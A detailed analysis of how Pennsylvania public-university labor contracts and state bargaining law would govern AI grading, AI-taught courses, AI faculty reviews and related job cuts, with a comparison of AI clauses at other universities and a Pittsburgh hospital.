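The workload article gives faculty little protection against larger classes. APSCUF and the Pennsylvania State System of Higher Education agreed on a normal load of 12 workload hours a term and a maximum of 24 a year, with extra pay beyond that. They also agreed on extra pay for anyone who has to prepare more than three different courses in a term. But a three-hour lecture course counts as three hours whether it has 30 students or 300. If AI did most of the grading, a university could double the class size without owing the professor anything more under that article.

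The contract does count students in some kinds of teaching. A professor can supervise at most 20 student teachers in a term without extra pay, and each intern counts as a third of a workload hour for professors who also teach courses. APSCUF could propose a similar formula for large classes that use AI grading. A university could then use the software but would have to share some of the savings with the person responsible for the course.

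Professors must also hold at least five office hours a week, in person or online. This requirement makes it harder for a university to leave all contact with students to a chatbot, though it doesn't guarantee professors' jobs.

### AI performance reviews

The contract protects faculty much more strongly against AI performance reviews, mainly because it spells out who evaluates them and how. A committee of at least three colleagues writes one evaluation, the department chair writes another, and the dean provides a performance review. Tenured faculty go through this every fifth year. For professors without tenure, the committee visits at least two classes a semester and the chair visits one a year, and an AI system could not replace those visits.

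Universities can't evaluate someone's teaching on "a single datum", so they can't use an AI score alone. Student surveys, the easiest material for software to process, also have limits. Universities must report the ratings as a distribution, not an average, so a dean could not ask a chatbot to reduce 200 responses to a score of 3.7 out of 5. If fewer than a third of the students in a course respond, the professor can leave the results out.

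Colleagues who observe an online course should see only about as much material as they would in one classroom visit. An AI system could read a whole semester of recordings and discussion posts in minutes, so a department that used one this way for peer observation would violate the rule's intent and probably its wording. The rule also assumes that the person under review does the teaching, so it would make little sense for an online course taught by AI.

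Deans have more freedom because they may use other "relevant and substantiated data" if they disclose it and let the professor respond. The disclosure rule prevents secret AI ratings, but a disclosed AI analysis of someone's syllabuses could qualify. The professor could still demand to know what substantiates it. The contract also doesn't forbid a dean to have AI draft the review.

Enforcement is the weak point. APSCUF can challenge a dean's review only if it was arbitrary, capricious or discriminatory, and no one can file a grievance over what the department committee or chair did. If committee members had a chatbot turn their notes into an evaluation and signed it without checking it, the professor could write a response for the file but could not take the committee to arbitration. Professors in their first two years are especially exposed, since they can challenge a decision not to renew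 them only on the same grounds as a dean's review or because the notice came late.

A clause aimed only at management would therefore not cover faculty who use AI to judge a colleague. APSCUF would also have to restrict its own members, or at least make them disclose when they use AI this way.

### Retrenchment and the cuts at Commonwealth University

Retrenchment, the System's word for laying off faculty, is the most immediate threat to jobs at the state universities. In late October 2026 Commonwealth University told 108 faculty that they might lose their jobs at the end of the academic year: 78 at Bloomsburg, 14 at Lock Haven and 16 at Mansfield. Unions had expected far fewer. APSCUF's *Media advisory* of October 20 referred to about 70 possible retrenchments, and Mash said the university had first announced "70-something" positions.

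The gap does not necessarily mean the university plans to cut 108 jobs. The contract requires it to warn tenured professors by October 30, so it may have warned more people than it needed to while it was still deciding. Mash called this "outrageous" and said it left hard-working people "petrified unnecessarily". APSCUF planned to file an unfair labor practice charge against the university and the State System. It also accused the university of wasting the period the contract sets aside for finding alternatives.

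No one in these disputes has blamed AI. At a press conference at the state Capitol on October 21, APSCUF and two other unions, AFSCME and SCUPA, blamed inadequate state funding and "questionable decisions" by university and System leaders, according to APSCUF's *Unions leaders call for funding, responsibility at press conference*. The university's formal reason also seems to be money, because it gave notice of possible retrenchment in the summer. The contract's deadline is August 1 for cuts due to "changes in finances" and April 1 for cuts due to shrinking programs or eliminated courses.

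The cuts still affect what APSCUF can win on AI. A System short of money will be reluctant to promise anyone a job, and a university with fewer professors has more reason to try AI in the courses that departing faculty taught. APSCUF's first faculty strike lasted three days and ended exactly ten years before the press conference. The current contract bars strikes, so another is unlikely before the summer of 2027.

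If a university wanted to retrench faculty because AI could do their work, it would have to cite a reason the contract permits. Eliminating a course is one, but a course that AI teaches still exists. The university would probably cite its finances and argue that the AI version is cheaper. For librarians, counselors and others who work mainly outside the classroom, it could also cite the elimination of a "duty or service", though APSCUF could object that a service hasn't been eliminated if a chatbot provides it.

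The contract would at least slow this down. To retrench tenured professors in May 2028 by eliminating courses, a university would have to bring the courses to the union by November 1, 2026, send a formal notice by April 1, 2027, and notify the professors by October 30, 2027. The process would take about 18 months from first warning to last paycheck, compared with roughly four for an advisor under Pitt's staff proposals. During that time, the university and the union would have to look for alternatives, such as moving professors to other departments or giving them online courses to teach. Online teaching could be a less useful alternative if AI were already teaching those courses.

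Universities also have less choice about whom to cut than Pitt would have with its staff. They must cut temporary faculty first, then the most recently hired faculty in the department, as long as those who remain are qualified to teach the remaining courses. Temporary faculty have no retrenchment rights, so they would probably be the first to lose work to AI and would not get the long warning.

Laid-off professors have preference for openings at other State System universities for three years or the length of time they worked at their own, whichever is shorter. The contract also bars a university from giving courses to a doctoral student, a visiting professor or an administrator when a qualified laid-off professor is available, but it has no such rule for software. If Bloomsburg laid off a historian and then used an AI tutor for the introductory survey course, the historian could not rely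 on these bans to get the course back.

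## What does Pennsylvania law make a university negotiate when it brings in AI?

If a contract has no rule on software, employees must rely on the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Public Employe Relations Act* (1970), or PERA. The act requires employers to negotiate some matters and lets them decide others alone, and a university's use of AI can involve both.

Under section 701, the employer and the union must bargain in good faith over the mandatory subjects, which are "wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment". Neither side has to concede, so a university could bargain in good faith over one of these subjects and still reject every union proposal.

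Section 702 exempts "matters of inherent managerial policy", or managerial prerogatives, from bargaining. Its examples include programs, standards of service, the budget, the selection and direction of personnel, and "utilization of technology", a phrase that Pitt and the State System have both borrowed. If a policy on one of these affects pay, hours or working conditions, the employer must meet and discuss the policy and its impact when the union asks, but the employer makes the final decision.

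### The balancing test

In 1975, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of section 702. That reading would have left little to bargain over, because almost every working condition involves a budget, a program or some technology. The case was about teachers in State College whose school district had refused to bargain over 21 items. The Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board (the Board) thought the district should have bargained over five of them, and two lower courts thought it didn't have to bargain over any.

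In *Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board v. State College Area School District*, Justice Nix wrote that a matter can be a mandatory subject of bargaining even if it touches on basic policy. The Board and the courts must ask whether the matter's impact on employees' pay, hours and working conditions "outweighs its probable effect on the basic policy of the system as a whole". Part of this test came from a Kansas court, which had asked how directly an issue affects the individual teacher. The public's interest in an effective and efficient service comes first in the weighing. Nix sent the 21 items in the case back to the Board without applying the test to them, and he wanted later disputes settled case by case. So nobody can be sure how the test applies to a new use of AI until someone brings a case.

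The court reaffirmed the test in a dispute between APSCUF and the State System. In *Association of Pennsylvania State College and University Faculties v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board*, Todd (2020) considered a policy that required faculty to undergo criminal background checks and report arrests. She accepted that a professor could lose a job because of the policy but found that the System's interest in protecting minors on campus weighed more. She also rejected the lower court's standard of whether bargaining would "unduly infringe" on the employer's responsibilities, because it seemed more favorable to employees.

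Managerial prerogatives are permissive subjects, meaning employers may bargain over them but don't have to. A subject is illegal to bargain over only if it conflicts with a statute, and Nix limited that category to agreements that a statute "explicitly and definitively" prohibits. Pitt and the State System could therefore agree to restrict AI even where PERA doesn't require them to bargain over it.

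The law is less clear on whether a university must negotiate over the effects of a decision it can make alone, which is known as impact bargaining. Section 702 requires employers only to discuss a policy's impact, but Todd wrote in a footnote that some consequences of the background checks "may be subject to impact bargaining". Her examples were who could see the records, how long universities would keep them and who would pay for the checks. She didn't have to settle the question because the System already seemed willing to negotiate over these matters.

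### When work leaves the bargaining unit

Unions do better when an employer gives their members' work to someone else. *State College and University Professional Association v. State System of Higher Education*, a Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board case, concerns a coordinator at East Stroudsburg University who used to help about 400 students choose a major. In January 2023 the university gave most of that work to two faculty advisors, who belong to a different union, APSCUF. A hearing examiner, the official who hears a case first, found that the State System had broken the law by not bargaining with the coordinator's union.

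The Board issued a final order in 2025, which may have changed the result, but the examiner relied on well-established rules. An employer must bargain before it moves even a small amount of work out of the unit, whether or not anyone loses a job or pay. The union normally has to show that only its members did the work. If others did some of it, the union can still win by showing that its members had a definite share and that the employer changed the split.

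The duty to bargain can apply even when unpaid volunteers take over the work. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1978) upheld the Board's finding that a school district that dismissed its paid teacher-aides and used volunteers instead had unlawfully refused to bargain.

Two cases about online courses come closest to AI teaching. MBM Law's *Cyber Learning's Impact on the Workforce*, a law firm's advice to school districts, describes both. In Rochester, the district laid off several teachers and the next year bought an online program that provided all health instruction. A health teacher stayed in the room to check students' progress but did no teaching or grading. In 2010 a hearing examiner ruled that this was a lawful use of technology because it had completely changed how students learned the subject. The examiner added that an employer can't use technology as a pretext for taking work away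 from the bargaining unit.

In Tredyffrin-Easttown, high school students could take Latin, German and programming courses taught by an online company's instructors, while an assistant principal supervised the computer lab. In 2011 the Board ruled against the district, which had moved courses its teachers used to teach to another employer's instructors and left its own teachers no role. The Board itself made this decision, so it carries more weight than the Rochester examiner's.

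The Board had made a similar distinction in 2005, in a dispute described in *Pennsylvania State Police v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board*. The police had moved dispatching to centers with new technology and put civilians in charge instead of police supervisors. The Board found that the technology had not removed the need for supervisors, so the police had replaced one group of people with another. That case arose under a separate law for police and firefighters, but its reasoning could apply to a university that used new software as a reason to hire lower-paid instructors.

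A later court ruling favors employers. In *Abington Heights School District v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board* (McCullough, 2022), the Commonwealth Court considered a district that paid a college to teach some of its high school students. The Board had told the district to bring the work back, but the court held that the arrangement was part of the district's control over its curriculum. The court also relied on a statute that specifically allows school districts to make such agreements, which wouldn't help a university, and on the fact that only eight students had gone to the college and no teacher seemed to have lost hours or pay.

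The opinion is unreported, so later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed to hear an appeal and then dropped the case without deciding it, in *Abington Heights SD v. PLRB AH Edu. Assoc, Aplt* (2023).

### A chatbot for students

Licensing a chatbot to help students study is probably a managerial prerogative, because it is a use of technology and a service to students, and has little direct effect on most employees. If a union asked, the university would have to meet and discuss the license, but could then sign the contract it wanted.

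The union would have a better case for negotiating over particular effects. If professors had to attend summer training, for instance, the university would probably have to negotiate over their hours and pay. The balance would also change if the university replaced paid tutors in the unit with the chatbot. The union could then argue that the university was taking away its members' work, though it would still have to show that giving work to software counts as moving it outside the unit.

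### AI grading

If a professor chooses to grade with AI, the union has nothing to bargain over, because the university hasn't changed anything. If a department requires AI grading, the university could cite "utilization of technology" and "standards of services" to argue that it doesn't have to bargain. It could also cite Rochester, where the teacher no longer did any grading. But the examiner in Rochester relied on a complete change in how the course worked. The union could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to software that grades the same essays in the same course, because that changes much less.

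The effects of AI grading bear more directly on wages and hours. If a graduate assistant's paid work fell from 20 hours a week to 12, the union would have a strong claim to bargain over the cut, even if Pitt could choose the software without bargaining. The same applies to pay for a professor who has to check the software's grades. Class size is harder to classify because it affects workload but also the budget and the number of students a university can serve. A university would probably call it educational policy.

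Graduate workers may have another argument that doesn't depend on the legal status of software. If Pitt cut assistants' grading hours and told professors to grade with Claude, the work would move from one group of people to another, as it did at East Stroudsburg, because professors belong to a different bargaining unit. The graduate union would have to show that its members used to do a definite share of the grading. Records of who graded which assignments, and for how many hours, would help. The argument would be weaker if individual professors made the change without instruction from Pitt.

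### AI in faculty reviews

The background-check case is the closest guide to how Pennsylvania law would treat AI that monitors faculty. Todd treated the policy as a way to gather information and its consequences as a separate matter. The State System had conceded that any discipline would still need just cause under the contract.

A university could argue that an AI system that scans recorded lectures also just gathers information. But the Todd decision rested heavily on the safety of children, and analyzing lecture style serves no comparable purpose. The university would have to rely on its interest in good teaching and its right to direct personnel, while the union would point to the system's effect on tenure, promotion and pay. The result would probably depend on how the university used the system. Helping professors improve their own lectures would probably be a managerial prerogative.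 Using the system's scores to decide who gets tenure would affect employees much more directly, and no ruling has settled whether a university must bargain over that use.

Even if the university could adopt the system without negotiating, the union could ask to negotiate over who sees the scores, how long the university keeps them and how a professor can correct an error. These questions closely resemble those in Todd's footnote. APSCUF could also file a grievance if the university's use of the system broke the contract's existing rules on evaluation, without proving that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining.

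### An AI course in place of a taught section

Universities have broad control over what they teach. In a 2003 case that McCullough describes, the Commonwealth Court ruled that a State System university could start a chemical biotechnology program without the approval of a joint committee with APSCUF. But the Board has treated who teaches a course as a separate question from whether to offer it. A university that replaced a section of introductory statistics with an AI-taught course would be changing who or what does the teaching.

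If an outside company supplied the course and had its employees answer students' questions and grade exams, the case would look like Tredyffrin-Easttown, and the university would probably have to bargain first. If one professor in the bargaining unit supervised the course in place of ten instructors, the university could rely on Rochester.

No Pennsylvania ruling has settled what happens if AI teaches a course without anyone in the unit. The usual rule refers to work transferred "to an employe outside the unit", and a university would argue that software isn't an employee. The union could answer that the volunteers in the 1978 case weren't employees either, and that the Board's test is whether the unit lost work. It could also point to Illinois, where an appeals court decided in 2017 that replacing union jobs with technology can be an unfair labor practice, according to the National Law Review.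 That case concerned a new fare system for Chicago's buses and trains, and the decision isn't binding in Pennsylvania.

The union probably has the better argument if the AI course has the same content and credit as the old section, because the university still needs the work and has only stopped using its employees to do it. But the question is new, and the Abington Heights ruling shows that a court may overturn the Board. The quality of the course could also matter, since the public interest comes first in the balancing test. The university would have a much stronger case if the AI course cost less and students learned just as much than if many of them failed.

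Instructors' reassignment, severance and pay would still be effects of the decision, whichever side won that argument. The union would need evidence of lost course sections and income. The court in Abington Heights gave the teachers' complaint little weight partly because they had no such evidence.

### Expired contracts and strikes

The expiry of Pitt's faculty contract doesn't let the university change pay or working conditions as it likes. In 1978, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed with the Board in *In Re Appeal of Cumberland Valley School District* that a district had refused to bargain in good faith when it changed medical coverage on its own around the time a contract ended. Even when talks are deadlocked, an employer can't impose its final offer if employees haven't gone on strike, according to LexPlug's summary of the 1993 ruling in *Philadelphia Housing Authority v. Pennsylvania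 Labor Relations Board*. Employees could therefore lose some legal protection if they strike.

Staff and graduate workers at Pitt, who have never had a contract, also have this protection, because the duty to bargain depends on a certified union. The protection is strongest for mandatory subjects. If an expired contract had limited a managerial prerogative, such as the choice of software, the university could argue that the limit ended with the contract. The two rulings on expired contracts don't settle that question.

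These employees may legally strike only after completing the state's procedures for resolving a deadlock, even if their employer has broken the law. If the parties haven't agreed within 21 days of starting negotiations, PERA requires them to call in state mediators. If mediation hasn't worked after 20 days, the Board may appoint a panel to investigate and recommend terms, which either side can reject. Once these steps are complete, a strike is legal unless it creates "a clear and present danger" to public health, safety or welfare. Strikers lose their pay. APSCUF's current contract also bans its members from striking.

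The legality of a strike can also depend on its subject. Nix described a private-sector rule that a union may not strike to force agreement on a permissive subject, and wrote that Pennsylvania had followed the same basic distinction. A strike over pay and workload would be easier to defend legally than one called only to stop Pitt from licensing a chatbot.

Faculty who jointly refused to use a required AI grading tool could also legally be on strike, because PERA's definition includes withholding part of one's duties. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2019) heard a case in which a union had told college faculty to stop doing assessment work while collecting full pay. The Board had refused to treat this as bad-faith bargaining because no court had ordered the faculty to end the refusal. A university in that position would probably have to ask a court for such an order first.

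### Challenging a change

If a university introduces AI without bargaining or refuses to meet and discuss, the union can file an unfair-practice charge with the Board. The union must file within four months of the act it is challenging, which could be a problem when AI spreads gradually. A department might try a grading tool in September, expand it in January and cut assistants' hours the next fall. By then the union could no longer challenge the original trial, but it could still challenge the cut in hours.

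A hearing examiner takes evidence and proposes a decision. Either side can ask the Board to change it, and the loser can go to court. The union has to prove its case. *Chester Upland School District v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board* lists three defenses for the employer: it didn't change its past practice, the change was a managerial prerogative, or the contract allowed the change.

If the union wins, the Board can order the employer to stop and to give people back their jobs, with or without back pay. In Abington Heights, it also ordered the district to cancel its agreement with the college and pay 6 percent interest on any losses, but the court reversed the decision. Unions don't always get that much. In *Com. v. Labor Relations Bd* (Craig, 1990), the state contracted out laundry work without bargaining. The hearing examiner recommended canceling the contract and returning the work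 to employees, but the Board changed the remedy.

These cases can take years. The Abington Heights dispute lasted from 2019 to 2023. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2026) was still ruling on a dispute between APSCUF and California University over an October 2016 poster about strikebreakers. A university could replace its AI system several times during a case that long.

### What an express AI clause adds

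An express contract clause would let a union avoid most of these arguments. If the contract said that only unit members may teach credit courses, and that software doesn't count as a member, nobody would have to decide whether an AI system is "an employe outside the unit". The union also wouldn't have to win the balancing test, because the university would already have agreed to the limit.

A contract clause would also be enforced differently. PERA requires every contract to provide for binding arbitration of disputes over its terms, and ignoring a binding award is an unfair practice. An arbitrator would decide whether the university had broken the clause, not whether the law had required it to negotiate one. But the clause would have to be specific. In the biotechnology case, APSCUF persuaded an arbitrator that the university needed the committee's approval, but the court overturned the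 award, partly because nothing in the contract gave the committee that power.

A badly written clause could leave a union worse off than no clause at all. If a contract reserves all decisions about technology to management, the university can use the third defense in Chester Upland, that the union agreed to the change. In the staff talks, the University of Pittsburgh tied its technology article to section 702, which could support a similar argument. A union that can't get a firm limit on AI might therefore do better to leave AI out of the contract and keep its rights under PERA, unless it can get a clause that at least guarantees early notice and bargaining over jobs, hours and pay.

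## Which AI clauses have other unions won, and what would they stop?

Several unions have won contract clauses on AI since 2024, but most would still let a university cut teaching jobs as long as one human remained in charge of each course. For example, a university could take four 30-student sections, each taught by a different part-time lecturer, and merge them into one course of 120 with an AI tutor and grader. It could then keep one lecturer and not renew the other three. Nobody would be laid off, because the three appointments would end with the term.

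The table shows how each type of clause would apply if these lecturers had it in their contract.

| Type of clause | Example | Status in early December 2026 | Would it stop the merger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructor of record | City University of New York | In force until November 30, 2027 | No, because one lecturer remains |
| No layoffs caused by AI | Eastern Illinois University | Agreed in 2026 | Probably not, because the university laid nobody off |
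| No union work assigned to AI | California State University | Union proposal, which the university rejected | Not directly, but the university couldn't assign the grading to AI |
| No AI performance reviews or monitoring | California State University | Union proposal, which the university rejected | No, but it would limit how the university chose who stayed |
| Notice and discussion | Brown University postdocs | In force, 2025–29 | No, but it might delay it |
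| Joint committee | Oregon State University | In force, 2024–29 | No, and the committee might not meet in time |
| Protection of staffing ratios | Allegheny General Hospital nurses | In force until October 13, 2029 | A comparable limit on class size would |

### A human instructor for every course

The Professional Staff Congress, which represents 30,000 faculty and professional staff at the City University of New York (CUNY), wanted a human teacher for every course. CUNY's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2025) covers March 2023 to November 2027. Members ratified it with a 90 percent majority, according to the union's website, PSC-CUNY.

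The key sentence, which AFT quotes in a guide to recent contract wins, defines the instructor of record as the "individual appointed to teach a course". For every course, "regardless of modality", that individual must hold an "Instructional Staff title". The union reads this as a ban on outsourcing teaching to AI or to people outside the instructional staff, though the sentence doesn't mention AI. That reading seems sound, since software can't hold a job title.

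This clause would stop CUNY from offering the course of 120 with no lecturer, or from buying it from a company that supplied its own instructors. It wouldn't stop the merger, because CUNY could comply by appointing the one remaining lecturer. "Instructor" here means the person with the appointment, however little of the course that person teaches.

Other parts of the contract would reduce the harm to part-timers. Those who teach a "jumbo" course get the same workload credit as full-time faculty, though each department or college decides which courses count as jumbo. From summer 2027, CUNY will pay part-time lecturers $7,100 for a three-hour course, so the four original sections would cost $28,400. If the department credited the merged course as two courses, CUNY would pay the remaining lecturer $14,200 and still save half. The other three would learn by May 31, about three months before classes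 began, that they had no fall appointment. A pilot program gives some long-serving part-timers two-year appointments, which might delay their job losses.

CUNY management's representatives were "strenuously opposed" to making a similar promise for work other than teaching, according to PSC-CUNY's *Our Bargaining Team*. The union didn't win that promise in 2025, but its president said it would return to the subject, according to NEA News' *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*. For now, the clause doesn't protect professional staff whose work an AI tutor might take over.

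California has written the same idea into law. SB 928 requires every instructor of record at California State University (Cal State) to be a qualified person, according to CalMatters. The office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the bill, announced that the governor had signed it and said it would help prevent AI from replacing faculty. But *SB 928* (2026), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, notes that Cal State employees may still use AI tools to assist them. The merged course would therefore satisfy the California law as easily as it would the CUNY contract.

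### Replacing a teacher or a task

The California Faculty Association, which represents more than 29,000 Cal State faculty, wanted to protect its members' work as well as the title of instructor. Its first proposal, *Artificial Intelligence* (November 20, 2025), would have barred Cal State from assigning any of the bargaining unit's work to generative AI. The union's 2026 proposals also cover other kinds of AI.

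California State University accepted only part of this. In its July 9 counterproposal, *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it agreed that AI can't be an instructor of record but rejected a sentence that would have kept AI from taking "other Unit 3 work", meaning everything else the union's members do.

That sentence matters especially to the unit's counselors, whose main work isn't teaching courses. The union had already contested an administrator's draft advice that students seek mental health support from AI tools when no campus counselor was available (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*). An instructor-of-record rule would not address that dispute.

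In the merged course, the rejected sentence would stop the university from assigning the grading to AI. One lecturer would then have to grade 120 students' work by hand, which might make the merger impractical. But the union's proposal also lets faculty decide whether to use AI in their own courses. If the lecturer used an AI grader to get through 120 essays, the university could argue that it hadn't assigned the grading to AI.

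Both sides did accept a sentence under which "faculty cannot use artificial intelligence systems to replace faculty-led instruction". This wording restricts the faculty, not the university, and leaves "replace" undefined. The three lecturers would argue that AI had replaced them, because it now does their former tutoring and grading. Under this wording, the university would probably win by arguing that the course is still "faculty-led" because a lecturer chooses the readings, gives the lectures and approves the grades.

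Even the agreed text might be hard to enforce. Cal State wants to put it in a separate memorandum. The first draft, California State University's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 26, 2026), described its contents as "general, aspirational principles" that were not meant to create new rights or obligations. The July version keeps that language but also includes a rule that AI "shall not" be an instructor of record. If Cal State broke that rule, an arbitrator would have to decide whether it was binding.

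Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan can use their own professional judgment about when AI should assist them, according to terms AFT quotes from their 2025–29 contract. The university also needs an employee's written consent to use AI to reproduce their voice or likeness. Under these terms, the remaining lecturer in the merged course would have good grounds to refuse the AI grader, and the university couldn't give its tutor the lecturer's voice without permission. The terms wouldn't help the three who had lost their jobs.

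### No layoffs because of AI

In 2026, Eastern Illinois University and its union, the University Professionals of Illinois, agreed on a memorandum that deals with jobs more directly. The memorandum, as quoted by AFT, bars the university from eliminating union positions "through layoffs" as a "direct result" of using generative AI. Both phrases would make it harder for the three lecturers to rely on this protection.

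A layoff normally ends a job that would otherwise have continued, whereas a nonrenewal lets a temporary appointment expire. Eastern has treated the two as different. In October 2025, it eliminated 44 staff positions through "layoffs and nonrenewals", according to The Daily Eastern News (2025). The union could still argue that the parties meant "layoffs" to include any job cut.

The memorandum also covers cuts in an employee's "appointment level", which probably means the share of a full-time job that the person works. A lecturer who lost one of two sections might be able to use this part. But the memorandum uses "should" for not reducing appointment levels and "shall" for not eliminating positions through layoffs, so the university could argue that keeping appointment levels is a goal rather than a duty.

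"Direct result" would be harder still to prove. Eastern blamed its 2025 cuts on falling revenue, due mainly to a decline in international students, and expected to save $2 million. A university with similar problems could give the same reason for merging four sections. The union would reply that one lecturer couldn't tutor and grade 120 students without AI, so AI had made the cut possible. An arbitrator might accept that and still decide that the deficit was the direct cause. The union would have a much better case if it found a budget document that listed the savings from the AI grader.

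Other unions have won wording that fits this case better. The 2025 contract for St. Paul's public school teachers, quoted in NEA News, bars officials from eliminating members of the bargaining unit as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting generative AI. The clause doesn't depend on the word "layoff", so it could cover nonrenewals. The loss of three jobs would also be foreseeable, since the university's plan needs only one lecturer. But the university could run the AI tutor alongside all four lecturers for a year before merging the sections, then argue that the job losses weren't immediate.

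Rowan College at Burlington County, in New Jersey, agreed that AI "shall not cause the replacement, displacement or reduction of any Unit Member's base workload". Of the agreed college clauses here, this one would give the three lecturers the best chance, because they would only have to show that AI caused their loss of work. The college could object that part-timers hired one term at a time have no base workload. It could also point to another sentence, which forbids cutting the number of union members "based solely upon" the use of AI. If the college had a deficit, it could argue that AI wasn't the only reason.

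Journalists at the *New Republic* have a contract that bars the magazine from laying people off because of AI or using AI to fill vacant positions. A similar clause at a university could apply after a nonrenewal, when the appointment has ended but students still need someone to teach them. The university would probably respond that the merger had left no positions vacant. To avoid that argument, the clause would have to cover abolished positions whose work the university gives to AI.

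A layoff clause can reverse layoffs when it applies. On May 31, 2026, an arbitrator ruled that Western Illinois University had violated its contract by laying off five faculty librarians and two other professionals. The university had to offer them their jobs back with back pay, AFT (2026) reported. They had waited about a year for the ruling. The three part-time lecturers would first have to persuade an arbitrator that losing their jobs counted as a layoff.

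### AI that evaluates faculty

The California Faculty Association's April 30 proposal, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would forbid Cal State to use AI "in assessment or evaluation of faculty performance" or for "employee monitoring". The June 29 version, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the same ban. Specifying "faculty performance" avoids the dispute that a ban on "AI evaluation" would invite over whether "evaluate" covers grading as well as employee reviews.

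Cal State rejected the ban on July 9 and instead proposed that software with AI features "shall not independently determine employment actions". The union declared an impasse that month, and mediation in September produced no agreement on AI. According to the California Faculty Association, the mediator sent the dispute on September 14 to factfinding, in which a three-person panel recommends terms that neither side has to accept. About 97 percent of the union's members then voted to authorize a strike, Farzan (2026) reported on November 20 in *CSU faculty could soon go on strike*. There is no sign of a settlement by early December.

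Neither version would stop the merger, but they would place different limits on how the university chose which lecturer to keep. Suppose an AI system scored recordings of all four lecturers' classes. The union's wording would bar the university from using those scores. Under Cal State's wording, a dean could look at the scores, keep the top-ranked lecturer and say that a human had made the decision.

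The St. Paul contract has a similar weakness. It protects teachers from a bad evaluation or other adverse action "solely on the basis of" AI-generated data. A principal who read an AI report and then visited one class would have a second basis for the decision, even if the visit didn't affect it.

The merged course would also create new records about the lecturer who stayed. The AI tutor might log how long students waited for a human reply, or how often the lecturer changed the grades it gave. The union's proposed ban on monitoring should stop Cal State from using AI to watch the lecturer this way. But the proposal doesn't define monitoring, so Cal State could claim it was only checking how well the software worked.

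Between April and June, the union made one concession that could matter more to the three lecturers than the rule on evaluation. In April, it proposed that neither using nor refusing AI could affect discipline or any other personnel decision. In June, it added an exception for when using AI is a "stated requirement of the position or assignment". The exception makes sense for someone hired to teach a course on AI, but the wording covers other jobs too. A university could make the AI tutor a stated requirement of the merged course and then pass over any lecturer who refused to use it.

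### Notice and discussion

Postdoctoral researchers at Brown University have one of the simplest AI clauses. Their 2025–29 contract, as AFT quotes it, requires Brown to notify the union of any AI policies "impacting working conditions" and discuss them at regular meetings. It sets no deadline for the notice, whereas the staff clause at Pitt, which isn't yet in force, would require 60 days.

If the four lecturers had Brown's clause, their university could argue that merging sections was a staffing decision, not an AI policy. Even if the clause applied, the university could tell the union about the plan shortly before carrying it out. Discussing the plan might persuade administrators to keep another lecturer, but the clause wouldn't require them to change anything.

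A discussion clause can have more effect if administrators take it seriously. The faculty contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington State, requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". Staff there decided not to turn on new AI features in the online learning system because the required discussion hadn't taken place, NEA News reported. A similar pause could delay the AI grader for a term and give the three lecturers another term of work, but the university could turn the grader on after the discussion.

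### Joint committees and the risk of a waiver

Oregon State University and its faculty union agreed to create a joint committee on generative AI for the length of their 2024–29 contract. It has at least six members, half from each side, and meets once a year unless they agree otherwise. In AFT's excerpt, the committee discusses AI's effects on working conditions but has no power to block anything. A university could plan, approve and start teaching the merged course between two annual meetings.

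A May 2025 agreement at Heartland Community College in Illinois entitles its committee to more information. The committee reviews proposed AI tools for teaching and grading and makes formal recommendations, but those alone wouldn't save the lecturers' jobs. When the committee asks, the college must also disclose supplier contracts, the tools' intended functions and their potential effects on faculty roles. If the lecturers' contract also had a clause against AI job cuts, that information could help them prove that AI was the reason for the merger.

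A committee can even weaken a union's position. The National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education warns in *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* that using a committee can lead to a "potential waiver of bargaining rights" over new technology. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a national faculty organization, hosts the document on its website.

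An employer could treat the committee as a substitute for bargaining. If the union demanded negotiations over the three lost jobs, the university could answer that both sides had already agreed to handle AI in the committee. In Pennsylvania, that argument would resemble the defense that the contract allowed the change. Whether it succeeded would depend on the wording, since agreeing to discuss a subject doesn't necessarily mean giving up the right to bargain over it.

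Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal dated August 4, shows how much a union could concede. It is unclear whether the union accepted it. The union could raise concerns about AI in a labor-management committee, but Harvard could use AI "in its sole discretion". The union would also withdraw its own AI proposals, and Harvard would bargain over the effects of AI only as far as federal law required. Under these terms, a union might negotiate severance for the three lecturers but would struggle to challenge the merger.

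Oregon State's agreement is safer because, according to the National Center, it preserves the union's usual contract rights and its right to negotiate over AI's effects, and perhaps over the decision to use AI. Any Pittsburgh union that accepts a committee could ask for similar wording. The union at Miami University in Ohio can also take violations of its committee agreement to arbitration. The National Center sees advantages in committees, which let the two sides study a complicated subject without holding up the whole contract, especially if they bring in outside experts.

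The AAUP and AFT want committees to have much more power than these. *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, sets out a bargaining wish list that the two organizations helped prepare with the UC Berkeley Labor Center. It calls for an elected board of faculty, staff and students that could veto the purchase or use of educational technology and make a university abandon a system that proved harmful or unhelpful.

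Most committee clauses in the guide are weaker because they only let workers study technology and make recommendations, but a few go further. One air traffic controllers' agreement gives a joint union-employer group shared control over decisions about a workplace tool. A communications workers' contract requires the company to pay for two full-time committee staff, one of whom the union selects. A university might call these examples unsuitable because they come from outside higher education, but they show that some employers have accepted more than an annual discussion.

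A board with a veto could reject the AI tutor and grader. The university could still merge the four sections without AI, but it would need another way for one lecturer to teach and grade 120 students.

### The nurses' contract and class size

On October 26, 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that runs through October 13, 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that it covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios (the number of patients per nurse) and nurses' clinical judgment. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *A first* (2026) called the terms "guardrails", but it is unclear what they forbid or how nurses can enforce them.

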